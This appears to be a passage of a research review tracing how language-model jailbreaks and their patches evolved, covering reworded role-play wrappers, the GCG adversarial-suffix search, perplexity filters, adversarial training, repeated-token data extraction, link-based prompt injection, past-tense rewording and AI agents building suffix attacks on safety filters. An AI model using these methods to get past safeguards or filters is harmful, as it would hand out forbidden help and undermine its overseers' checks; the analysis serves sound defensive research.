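Wrappers written after the snapshot would be a much better test, because OpenAI could not have trained on them. The test set probably contains a few, because the latest prompt in five of the 11 larger communities dates from after 6 November, and the five prompts tested from each community always included the latest. Shen and colleagues do not report separate results for these later prompts.

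Three wrappers from the smaller communities, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still had success rates above 0.8 in November. Jailbreaks from semi-private servers could plausibly survive longer, but three cases are too few to show it.

### Rewording the blocked wrappers

Shen and colleagues next tried to get the blocked wrappers past the November safeguard by rewording them. They translated the wrappers into Chinese and back, asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase them using two instructions, or used a program to add typing errors to 1%, 5% or 10% of the words. These are all second-level changes, which keep the character and the technique the same.

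One way to read the results is to ask how much of the success lost to the patch the rewording recovered:

*R* = (*S*reworded − *S*after) / (*S*before − *S*after)

Here *S*before is the original wording's success rate on the March snapshot, *S*after is its rate on the November snapshot, and *S*reworded is the new wording's rate on the November snapshot. If *R* is 0, the patch works as well against the new wording as against the original. If *R* is 1, rewording has cancelled the patch's effect.

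For the average wrapper with 5% typing errors, *R* = (0.388 − 0.103) / (0.685 − 0.103) = 0.285 / 0.582, or about 49%. For the best wrapper with 10% typing errors, *R* = (0.857 − 0.477) / (0.998 − 0.477) = 0.380 / 0.521, or about 73%. The other results follow in the same way:

| Rewording | Average success | *R* | Best wrapper's success | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | – | 0.477 | – |
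| Translation and back | 0.344 | 41% | 0.600 | 24% |
| Paraphrase, first instruction | 0.376 | 47% | 0.687 | 40% |
| Paraphrase, second instruction | 0.359 | 44% | 0.714 | 45% |
| Typing errors, 1% of words | 0.269 | 29% | 0.517 | 8% |
| Typing errors, 5% of words | 0.388 | 49% | 0.778 | 58% |
| Typing errors, 10% of words | 0.279 | 30% | 0.857 | 73% |

By these figures, the patch kept somewhat more than half of its effect against the average reworded wrapper. Adding errors to 10% of the words raised the average wrapper's success rate less than adding them to 5%, possibly because the extra errors also made the wrapper's instructions harder to follow.

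Shen and colleagues allowed several attempts when measuring these percentages. Beating the original wording took a mean of 7 to 10 rewordings for the average wrapper and 1.6 to 3.3 for the best one. The original wording did not get extra tries, so some of the apparent recovery may come from those tries and not from the rewording. The percentages overstate what one rewording does, but they are still a fair guide to what a patient attacker could do, since an attacker can also try ten times.

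The figures for the best wrapper may also come from different wrappers in March, in November and after rewording, so the 73% may not describe the recovery of any single jailbreak.

Even with 5% typing errors, the average wrapper succeeded less often (0.388) than a plain request (0.416). Some of the recovered success may come from questions that the model would have answered anyway once it no longer recognised the wrapper, such as those about legal opinions or political lobbying. The published figures are averages over all 13 categories, so they don't show the success rate for illegal activity alone. The best wrapper succeeded at a rate of 0.857, about twice that of plain requests, so at least one reworded jailbreak was working again.

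### What happened to the protection in 2024

Liu, Cong and colleagues later extended their 2023 study, *Robustness Over Time*, to newer models, including a GPT-3.5 snapshot from January 2024. They used three programs that produce jailbreaks automatically, rather than the role-play prompts that people had posted. GPTFuzz starts from human-written wrappers and changes them at random. PAIR uses one language model to keep revising a prompt according to how the target responds. TAP works similarly but explores several lines of revision at once. The table gives refusal rates, so higher is safer.

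| Attack | June 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.144 | 0.562 | 0.250 |
| PAIR | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.231 |
| TAP | 0.287 | 0.387 | 0.287 |

The November snapshot was again the most resistant. Its refusal rate rose by 0.418 against GPTFuzz but by only about 0.1 against PAIR and TAP. One would expect this from a safeguard that recognises known wrappers, because GPTFuzz builds on wrappers people had already written. The PAIR and TAP results are the closest these studies come to a test of new wrappers.

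By January, GPT-3.5 had lost three quarters of its gain against GPTFuzz and all of its gain against the other two. The cause may have been false positives or other side effects. The November snapshot was unusually bad at ordinary tasks. When Liu, Cong and colleagues had it classify short texts as positive or negative without examples, it scored 0.189, while the other two snapshots scored 0.874 and 0.742. It often failed to answer in the requested format. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's new safety systems may have caused this, but they could not check.

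For both models, the version that resisted jailbreaks better was also worse at following instructions. That weakness could explain a good part of GPT-4's improvement in June 2023. It is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3.5 in November, because poor instruction-following alone would not be expected to make a model refuse to add 1 and 1.

GPT-4 went through a similar reversal. Its refusal rate against GPTFuzz rose from 0.206 in the June 2023 snapshot to 0.537 in January 2024, then fell to 0.137 in April. GPT-4o improved with each snapshot, from 0.219 in May 2024 to 0.550 in November. A jailbreak that starts working again may therefore be a new variant or the old text used on a model that has lost its protection.

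### How quickly jailbreaks drift

Piet and colleagues instead kept the safeguard fixed and let the jailbreaks change. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They used the first month of prompts, with human-checked labels, to train a classifier built on a small open model from Meta, then ran it on the remaining nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

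This is a large relative increase, but the classifier still caught about 19 out of 20 jailbreaks at the end of the year. If it were a patch, it would appear to transfer very well to later jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues could nearly eliminate the remaining misses through self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own labels. It works like this:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train a classifier on them.
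2. The classifier labels the next week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and nobody checks its labels.
3. The researchers add these prompts and labels to the training data and train the classifier again.
4. The new classifier labels the following week's prompts, and so on.

Suppose someone posts a slightly altered DAN in April. The March classifier recognises it, and the prompt becomes a training example that helps the April classifier recognise a more heavily altered DAN in May. The method works only if each alteration is small. If a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, the classifier will label it harmless, and training will reinforce the mistake.

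In this dataset, the steps were small enough for self-training to work as well as human labeling. When set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed classifier caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one caught 99.7%. Having people label every prompt each week would have given the same result as self-training. Later work on rapid response also relies on updating safeguards soon after new jailbreaks appear.

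Self-training did worse when the classifier started with one week of labelled prompts instead of a month. At a setting that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the self-trained classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, while one trained on the same week and never updated caught 98.0%. The self-trained classifier did even worse when it was retrained less often.

This result differs from the paraphrase results most likely because the attackers had different aims. Ordinary typing errors got many wrappers past OpenAI's safeguard within ten tries, yet a classifier from early 2023 recognised nearly everything people were posting in December. Shen and colleagues reworded prompts specifically to get past the safeguard that had blocked them. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. The people who wrote the prompts could not have known about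 it, because it did not exist yet. They may have been trying to get around OpenAI's safeguards, but a prompt changed to get past one safeguard can still contain plenty that another recognises. Once a company deploys a classifier, users have a reason to evade it, and jailbreaks could change much faster.

The data may also make drift look slower than it was. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 wrappers from JailbreakChat. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten wrappers at random. On average, half the time they favoured wrappers with the most votes, to imitate novices, and otherwise those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They gave each copy a different forbidden request. The same wrapper can appear many times, so a classifier trained on it in the first month only has to recognise the same text again. This repetition is the first level of change,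 where even a very narrow patch should work.

Some of the apparently new wrappers may not have been new either. Piet and colleagues dated each wrapper's appearance to the day its vote total peaked. According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, a wrapper that entered the simulation in the autumn could have been months old.

The other 900 or so jailbreaks are better evidence because they are real prompts with real dates, mostly from the collection by Shen and colleagues. But Piet and colleagues found 223 of them by searching for phrases common in known universal jailbreaks, which favours prompts that resemble older ones. Piet and colleagues also give no separate miss rate for this group, so the rate for wrappers that were actually new could be much higher than the overall rate.

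*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, a 2025 study, uses a harder test, leaving one type of jailbreak out of the training data entirely and testing whether the classifier can recognise it. Piet and colleagues ran a similar check with two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from their dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, their self-trained classifier caught only 14% of those made with GCG and 10% of those made with AutoDAN.

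They had more success with "active monitoring", which tests what a wrapper does instead of what it looks like. When a response appears harmful, a language model separates the wrapper from the request. The system then puts ten other forbidden requests into the wrapper, each from a different category of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the responses cover at least five categories of harm, the system flags the wrapper as a jailbreak.

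Active monitoring caught 79% of the harmful GCG prompts and 51% of the harmful AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It is less accurate than the self-trained classifier and can start only after a harmful answer has been produced. Piet and colleagues therefore see it mainly as a way to find new jailbreaks, which people can examine and add to the classifier's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tries to automate this step by treating unfamiliar prompts as possible new attacks and updating itself on those it detects.

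## Adversarial suffixes, 2023 to 2026

The GCG prompts that Piet and colleagues' classifier mostly missed contain no story or character. GCG is a program that searches for an adversarial suffix, a short and often nonsensical string that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden request when added to the end of it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced the method on 27 July 2023. The suffix is the wrapper, and anyone who can run the program can replace a blocked suffix without thinking of a new trick.

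### How the search works

Zou and colleagues needed a goal that would suit any request, because a suffix fitted to one harmful answer would be useless for other questions. They therefore looked for a suffix that makes the model begin by agreeing. For the bookseller's chatbot, the target could be "Sure, here is the murderer's name". A refusal would be an odd continuation of that opening, as it would be after the cheerful first phrase that Wei and colleagues had asked for. The target also repeats the request, because with "Sure" alone the program might find a suffix that changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

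A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the target consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₕ, the program tries to minimise this loss:

*L* = −[log *p*(*t*₁ | request, suffix) + log *p*(*t*₂ | request, suffix, *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₕ | request, suffix, *t*₁ … *t*ₕ₋₁)]

The loss is low when the model is likely to write the whole target. It is about 6.9 if the chance is 1 in 1,000 and about 0.7 if the chance is 1 in 2.

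The hard part is the search. A program attacking an image classifier can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but it can't change a token slightly, only swap it for another. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible swaps at each step, too many to test. GCG (short for "greedy coordinate gradient") narrows them down:

1. The program starts with a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens.
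2. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would help.
3. It keeps the 256 most promising swaps for each position, or 5,120 in all.
4. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and measures the actual loss.
5. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and returns to step 2, for 500 steps in total.

The program needs step 4 because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a whole token is a larger one. Over a full run, the program tests about 256,000 suffixes.

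To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. On Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, the resulting suffix worked on 84% of 100 held-out requests. AutoPrompt, an older method that chooses one position before looking for swaps, succeeded on 35%. On Vicuna 7B, an open model with much weaker safety training, both methods reached 98%.

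Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI could run this search on ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues ran it on open models instead, summing the losses from two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, two sizes of Guanaco as well. They then tried the finished suffixes on the closed models.

### Transfer to closed models

Zou and colleagues tested 388 new requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

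| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
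| Any of the four suffixes above | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row, which people usually quote, flatters the attack. It counts a request as answered if any of three short suffixes or the long joined one worked, so each request got four tries, compared with one in the first row. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also drew eight responses to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, which gave each request up to 32 chances. Even so, the effect is very large, since a single suffix made without any access to GPT-3.5 got it to answer nearly half of the requests.

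The joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 than the short ones because GPT-4 often couldn't interpret such a long string and replied with a request for clarification. Longer searches did not always help either. In the second half of a run, the loss kept falling slowly, but the suffix began to work less often on other companies' models, probably because it had overfit to the open models.

One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and got answers to nearly all of them. Suffixes alone almost never worked on Claude 2, but it complied in one example where the researchers first started a word game that substituted other words for the key terms of the request.

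Zou and colleagues were cautious about attributing the low figures for Claude 2 to better safety training. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and in image recognition, attacks transfer especially well between a model and its imitators, so a suffix from Vicuna might work on GPT-3.5 but not on Claude. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou's co-author Kolter thought Vicuna's link to ChatGPT could not explain the attacks' success on other companies' models. He considered it more likely that all the models had picked up similar odd patterns from similar pretraining text, but called this a hypothesis.

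### What the companies blocked

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. According to Cade Metz's *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023), they disclosed their methods earlier in the week the paper came out. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he tried a published suffix on ChatGPT on publication day and it still worked.

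WIRED reported that by the following week OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each blocked the exploits described in the paper. Kolter then sent the magazine some new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these." In terms of the five levels of change, the patches stopped the same text but not new wrappers made with the same technique. Nobody published success rates for the new strings, so they may have worked less often than the old ones, though an attacker who can generate thousands needs only a few to work.

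Zou and colleagues wrote on their project page that the exact strings they published would probably stop working. They added that their method could produce a virtually unlimited number of others, and that it was unclear whether companies could ever fully patch the weakness.

In a talk that December, Kolter said he did not think any company had done more than add a text-matching rule for the exact string published in the press. About two months before the talk, however, the attacks stopped working on ChatGPT altogether. It would begin an answer, then back up and decline to continue. Kolter believed that a moderation model was checking the output and that OpenAI later removed it because it interfered with normal use, though he could not confirm either point. By the time of the talk, the attacks worked again. His suffix succeeded on GPT-3.5 on the first try, though he had warned the audience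 that it worked only about half the time.

If Kolter was right, OpenAI briefly had a patch that worked against new suffixes as well as old ones, and withdrew it because it made ordinary conversations worse, not because attackers had defeated it. This account is only plausible, since it rests on one outsider's observation of the chatbot and OpenAI gave no explanation.

### Perplexity filters and readable suffixes

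Researchers outside the companies looked for properties that all suffixes share, such as fragility. Typing errors made many blocked role-play wrappers work again in Shen and colleagues' tests, but they tend to ruin a suffix, which depends on an exact sequence of tokens. SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this fragility. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) describes its own version, which makes six copies of each prompt and randomly changes 10% of the characters in each. Because suffixes are fragile, attackers also gain little by rewording a blocked one, so they run the search again, which is a third-level change.

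The other property is that GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and a program can measure this as perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the formula

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | all earlier tokens))

where a language model supplies the probabilities. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter scores each prompt, usually with GPT-2, a small open model, and rejects those above a threshold.

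The threshold for a perplexity filter is hard to set. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad", and 1,044.97 for the misspelled "This film is goodd". *ArtPrompt* (2024) used a threshold of 175.57, the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in its test set. If both papers used the same version of GPT-2, that filter would allow the first sentence and block the other two, although all three are harmless.

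*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* sets its threshold in much the same way, aiming for no false positives on natural requests. But the method guarantees only that the filter accepts the requests in the test set, which are tidy English instructions. Real users also send code, very short messages and text with typing errors.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters about a month after the GCG paper. The plain version scores the whole prompt at once, so a long prompt can hide a short suffix. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 50 and a suffix has one of 5,000, a prompt with twenty tokens of each has a perplexity of 500, well above ArtPrompt's threshold. With 180 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the perplexity is only about 79, and the prompt passes. The windowed version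 scores short stretches separately and rejects the prompt if the perplexity of any stretch is too high.

The plain and windowed perplexity filters both stopped practically all ordinary GCG suffixes. This is protection at the third level, since neither filter needed earlier examples of a suffix to block it. Jain and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack by adding a term to the search that favoured low perplexity. The new suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Suffixes that pass a filter may still fail to jailbreak the model behind it, because a search with two goals usually does worse on each.

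The filters again produced false positives, flagging about one in ten harmless prompts on average, and Jain and colleagues considered filtering alone heavy-handed. Alon and Kamfonas, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), found the same problem when they tested plain perplexity filtering on a wide range of ordinary prompts. They then trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length, which largely removed the false positives and still caught most of the suffixes in their test set.

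Two groups of researchers responded with readable attacks, and both named their method AutoDAN. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) began with a hand-written prompt of the DAN type and changed it over many generations, keeping and recombining the versions that worked best. They measured an average perplexity of about 1,500 for GCG's prompts and below 50 for those of their AutoDAN. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their attack succeeded on about 61% of requests and GCG on about 45%, although any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success.

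The other AutoDAN, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), is closer to GCG. Like GCG, it uses gradients, but it writes the suffix one token at a time from left to right, choosing tokens that both advance the attack and read naturally. The resulting text got past perplexity filters and often resembled tricks people had invented by hand. When the search used only one open model, the readable suffixes also transferred to closed models better than gibberish did. A readable suffix is still a third-level change, because the technique remains an automated search for a suffix. Perplexity filters covered only the part of that level where the suffix looks strange.

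A perplexity filter remains useful against a careless attacker. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* still used one as a baseline defence in August 2026. But Jain and colleagues proposed both the filter and an attack that weakened it in the same paper, and the AutoDAN papers appeared within about two months.

### Training against the search

Zou and colleagues had ended their paper by asking whether companies could train models to resist these attacks. The obvious method was adversarial training, which OpenAI had already used on ChatGPT. It had been the most effective defence in image recognition, but Kolter, who had worked on that problem for years, said it reduced accuracy so much that nobody used it in practice.

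Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to a language model in *HarmBench*, a paper that also introduced a standard test for jailbreaks. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of suffixes and updates some of them with a few GCG steps each time the model changes, so the suffixes improve along with the model. The model learns to refuse requests that carry these suffixes, while ordinary conversations in the training data help keep it useful. Training against a fixed list of suffixes would have taught the model little about new ones, and running a full GCG search at every training step would have taken far too long.

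R2D2 worked very well against GCG. Fresh searches on the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it succeeded on about 6% of requests, compared with roughly 30% on Meta's Llama 2 chat models. R2D2 therefore passed a third-level test, because the searches produced suffixes that the model had never seen. Blocking published strings had failed the same test within a week.

The protection did not extend far beyond the technique. TAP, the prompt-revising program, still succeeded on about 61% of requests. Switching to TAP is a fourth-level change because it doesn't use suffixes. In April 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion went further with a two-part method in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. A person writes a prompt template, adjusting it to the target model if necessary. A program then changes a suffix at random and keeps each change that makes the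 model more likely to begin with a word like "Sure". The method needs the probabilities of the model's first words but no gradient, so it is simpler than GCG and also works on some closed models.

Their usual template did little against R2D2, even with a suffix. They then tried a template that shows the model examples to imitate, and found R2D2 unusually sensitive to it. That template alone succeeded on 90% of 50 requests, and adding the random search raised the rate to 100%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The requests and the judge differed from those in *HarmBench*, so its 6% is not directly comparable with this 100%, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. The suffix added only the last 10 percentage points. R2D2 failed mainly because the new template was a fourth-level change that its training had not covered.

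This fits mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Claude v1.3, which refused nearly all role-play but was vulnerable to other techniques. R2D2 is better evidence than Claude v1.3 because its makers published how they trained it. It also shows that a single test can mislead, since someone who ran only GCG would have concluded that R2D2 was several times safer than Llama 2.

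### How reliably suffixes transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, questioned a different part of the original result. "Trigger" is their word for a suffix. They repeated Zou and colleagues' searches on Vicuna and Guanaco, made three suffixes with each of the three model combinations, and tried them on 13 open models. They reported how much a suffix raised the success rate compared with requests without one.

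Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On three of these, Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. The suffixes transferred inconsistently to the other models. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B but failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had not had this kind of safety training.

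Searching for suffixes directly on the preference-trained models did not help much. Suffixes made for Llama 2 13B Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, and suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for a single suffix on Llama 2 7B Chat. Meade and colleagues averaged over several searches and used more varied requests and a different judge, which would explain some of the gap, but a large part of it probably comes from luck in the search. Of three suffixes made for both sizes of Llama 2 together, two produced no harmful answers.

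This correction to the word "universal" is fair but limited. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They pointed out that OpenAI might have patched either model without announcing it, so the GPT-4 result could reflect a fix or a suffix that would never have worked. They stressed that they were claiming only that most searches fail to find a transferable suffix, not that none exist. The journal version of their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), described suffixes as "not consistently transferable" instead of "not universal".

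An average over searches describes what one run is likely to produce, but an attacker can run the search many times and keep the best suffix. Zou and colleagues did this in part when they counted any success among four. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on Gemma 7B and on all three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, including the two that had seemed robust in Meade and colleagues' results. The low figures on those models therefore reflect the limits of GCG at least as much as the models' safety.

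In a side experiment, Meade and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, and fine-tuned it on answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat, including refusals. Without a suffix, the new model answered an average of only 0.2% of requests across five sets of harmful requests. Yet suffixes began to work on it within the first few steps of a search, much sooner than on Llama 2 7B Chat. A company that patched a model with example refusals, and then checked only that it refused plain requests, could easily miss that the model was still vulnerable to suffixes.

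### Suffix methods from AI agents

Suffixes can also defeat filters that use a language model. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Kolter's group ran GCG on it the same day and found a string that made it label anything as safe. According to Kolter, Meta responded that it had not designed the model to withstand such attacks.

By 2026 people no longer had to design the search themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, develop new suffix methods from more than 30 earlier ones. They tested the results on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model from OpenAI that companies can use as a filter. The test used 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new method got 80% of them past the filter, compared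 with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. The attacker only had to make the model print a particular harmless word, so this was not a jailbreak test in the usual sense. The best new methods succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% after extensive tuning. The agents had developed the new methods on unrelated models and without this task in mind.

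Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning parts of existing methods, and new ideas were rare. This casts doubt on the older test results, since a defence may have withstood the published attacks only because nobody had tuned the attacks properly. Both results come from third-level tests, with new suffixes found by better versions of a familiar kind of search.

The methods in *Claudini* still need the weights of the model under attack, so nobody outside the company can run them directly on a closed chatbot. But if a company screens prompts to its chatbot with an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, anyone can download that filter and search for suffixes that get past it. For the attack to work, the chatbot would also have to answer the prompt with the suffix attached.

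## Fixes fitted to one published form, November 2023 to December 2024

Outsiders can rarely date a patch to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's filter against the repeated-word attack, which makes a model reproduce parts of its training data, is an exception. Researchers published the attack on 28 November 2023, Dropbox engineers got past the filter on 8 January 2024, and OpenAI had widened the filter by 29 January. The attack is data extraction rather than a jailbreak in the strict sense, because the user gets no forbidden advice, but it still gets around the model's training.

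### Repeated words

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a single word forever. The model wrote the word several hundred times and then "diverged" into unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some came word for word from web pages. The researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of internet text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

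The choice of word mattered because GPT-3.5 processes text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A common word is often one token, while a rarer string takes several. "Accomplishment" is one token with a space before it and three without. Nasr and colleagues found that only single-token words caused divergence. When they asked the model to repeat a word of several tokens, it either kept repeating the word correctly or declined.

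The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. By then OpenAI had begun to filter prompts that repeated a single token many times. ChatGPT refused when a reporter tried the attack for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. ChatGPT also began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as terms of service violations, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

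Nasr and colleagues expected such a fix to be incomplete. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post released with the paper, they distinguished an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. A filter for repeated words stops the exploit, but the model has still memorised its training data and can still diverge, so a very different prompt might extract the same data.

The prompt that got past the filter was not very different. Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, found it by chance during security testing (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024, *Bye Bye Bye*). The engineers filled a prompt with 2,048 copies of a two-token string, the name of a software tool joined to another word. GPT-3.5 responded with sentences from the tool's documentation, including more than 100 matching tokens. The next day, 12,000 copies of a two-token phrase got GPT-4 to produce a passage from Genesis,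 though not on every attempt.

OpenAI did not publish its filtering rule. If A and B are two tokens, the original attack has the form A A A A and Dropbox's has the form A B A B. A filter that checks for consecutive copies of a token would miss the second.

The filter was reasonable, since Nasr and colleagues had reported that longer words never worked. The results probably differ because Nasr and colleagues asked the model to write the repetitions, while Dropbox put them in the prompt. When Dropbox asked GPT-4 to write a two-token phrase forever, it repeated the phrase faithfully for more than 10,700 tokens.

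Dropbox reported its findings on 24 January, and on 29 January it saw OpenAI's models reject the two-token string as well. Dropbox had got past the first patch by changing only the repeated text, which is at most a third-level change. The second patch took five days at most and probably inconvenienced ordinary users very little, because few people need to send a chatbot the same phrase thousands of times.

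OpenAI also had some earlier warning that the problem was broader than one prompt. In July 2023, Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues reported in *Don't you (forget NLP)* (2023) that 350 carriage returns between two questions made GPT-3.5 ignore the first. They shared this with OpenAI, and by October Dropbox had traced such effects to repeated tokens.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues later clarified the underlying cause in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of open models, mainly Llama 2. A language model gives the first token of a text an unusually large share of its attention (the weight it puts on each token when processing the others), which helps it write fluently. In Llama 2, the first attention layer detects this token because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. A long run of one token produces almost the same signal as that token alone,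 so neurons in the next layer mark the copies as if each were the start of a text, and the model drifts away from its instructions.

Yona and colleagues also found groups of different tokens that set off the same reaction, so an attacker may not need exact repetition. A filter for repeated phrases would miss these too. They did not measure how often this variant leaks training data or try it on ChatGPT, so the gap in OpenAI's second filter is plausible but not demonstrated. Their own fix holds the responsible neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. It changed scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points, but it leaves the memorised text in the model.

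In 2025 OpenAI fixed the flaw behind Radware's *ShadowLeak* attack, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI later barred ChatGPT from altering links. Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around that rule by supplying a ready-made link for each letter and digit. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 16 December, almost three months after Radware reported it.

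### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used no wrapper and only changed the request to the past tense. A user of the bookseller's chatbot would ask who readers of the first edition found out the murderer was.

The experiment used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request in the past tense up to 20 times, and the request counted as answered if any version worked. A second experiment did the same with the future tense. The table gives the share of requests answered, as judged by GPT-4.

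| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The extra tries explain part of the increase, but a single past-tense version worked on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. Under a stricter judge, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o's rate after 20 tries was 65% instead of 88%. The method worked best on topics such as hacking and fraud. It did worse on harassment and sexual content, probably because those requests contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense.

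Requests rewritten in the future tense worked less well than those in the past tense on every model, most clearly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more refusals of future or hypothetical requests, or that models may treat questions about history as less harmful. But the future tense still worked on most requests with GPT-4o, so that model's weakness was not specific to the past tense.

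GPT-4o did resist an older attack. Suffixes made on Vicuna worked on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with GPT-4o, as scored by the Llama judge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion interpret this as a newer model having been patched against a known attack while remaining open to a new one. The suffixes may instead have transferred badly to GPT-4o, as many suffixes do. GPT-4o's resistance to them did not protect it against requests rewritten in the past tense. The past-tense attack succeeded most often on R2D2, the model trained against suffixes.

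Andriushchenko and Flammarion then built their own patch, one of the few whose training data and side effects are both public. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data so that the model would not learn to refuse everything, and measured how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

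| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

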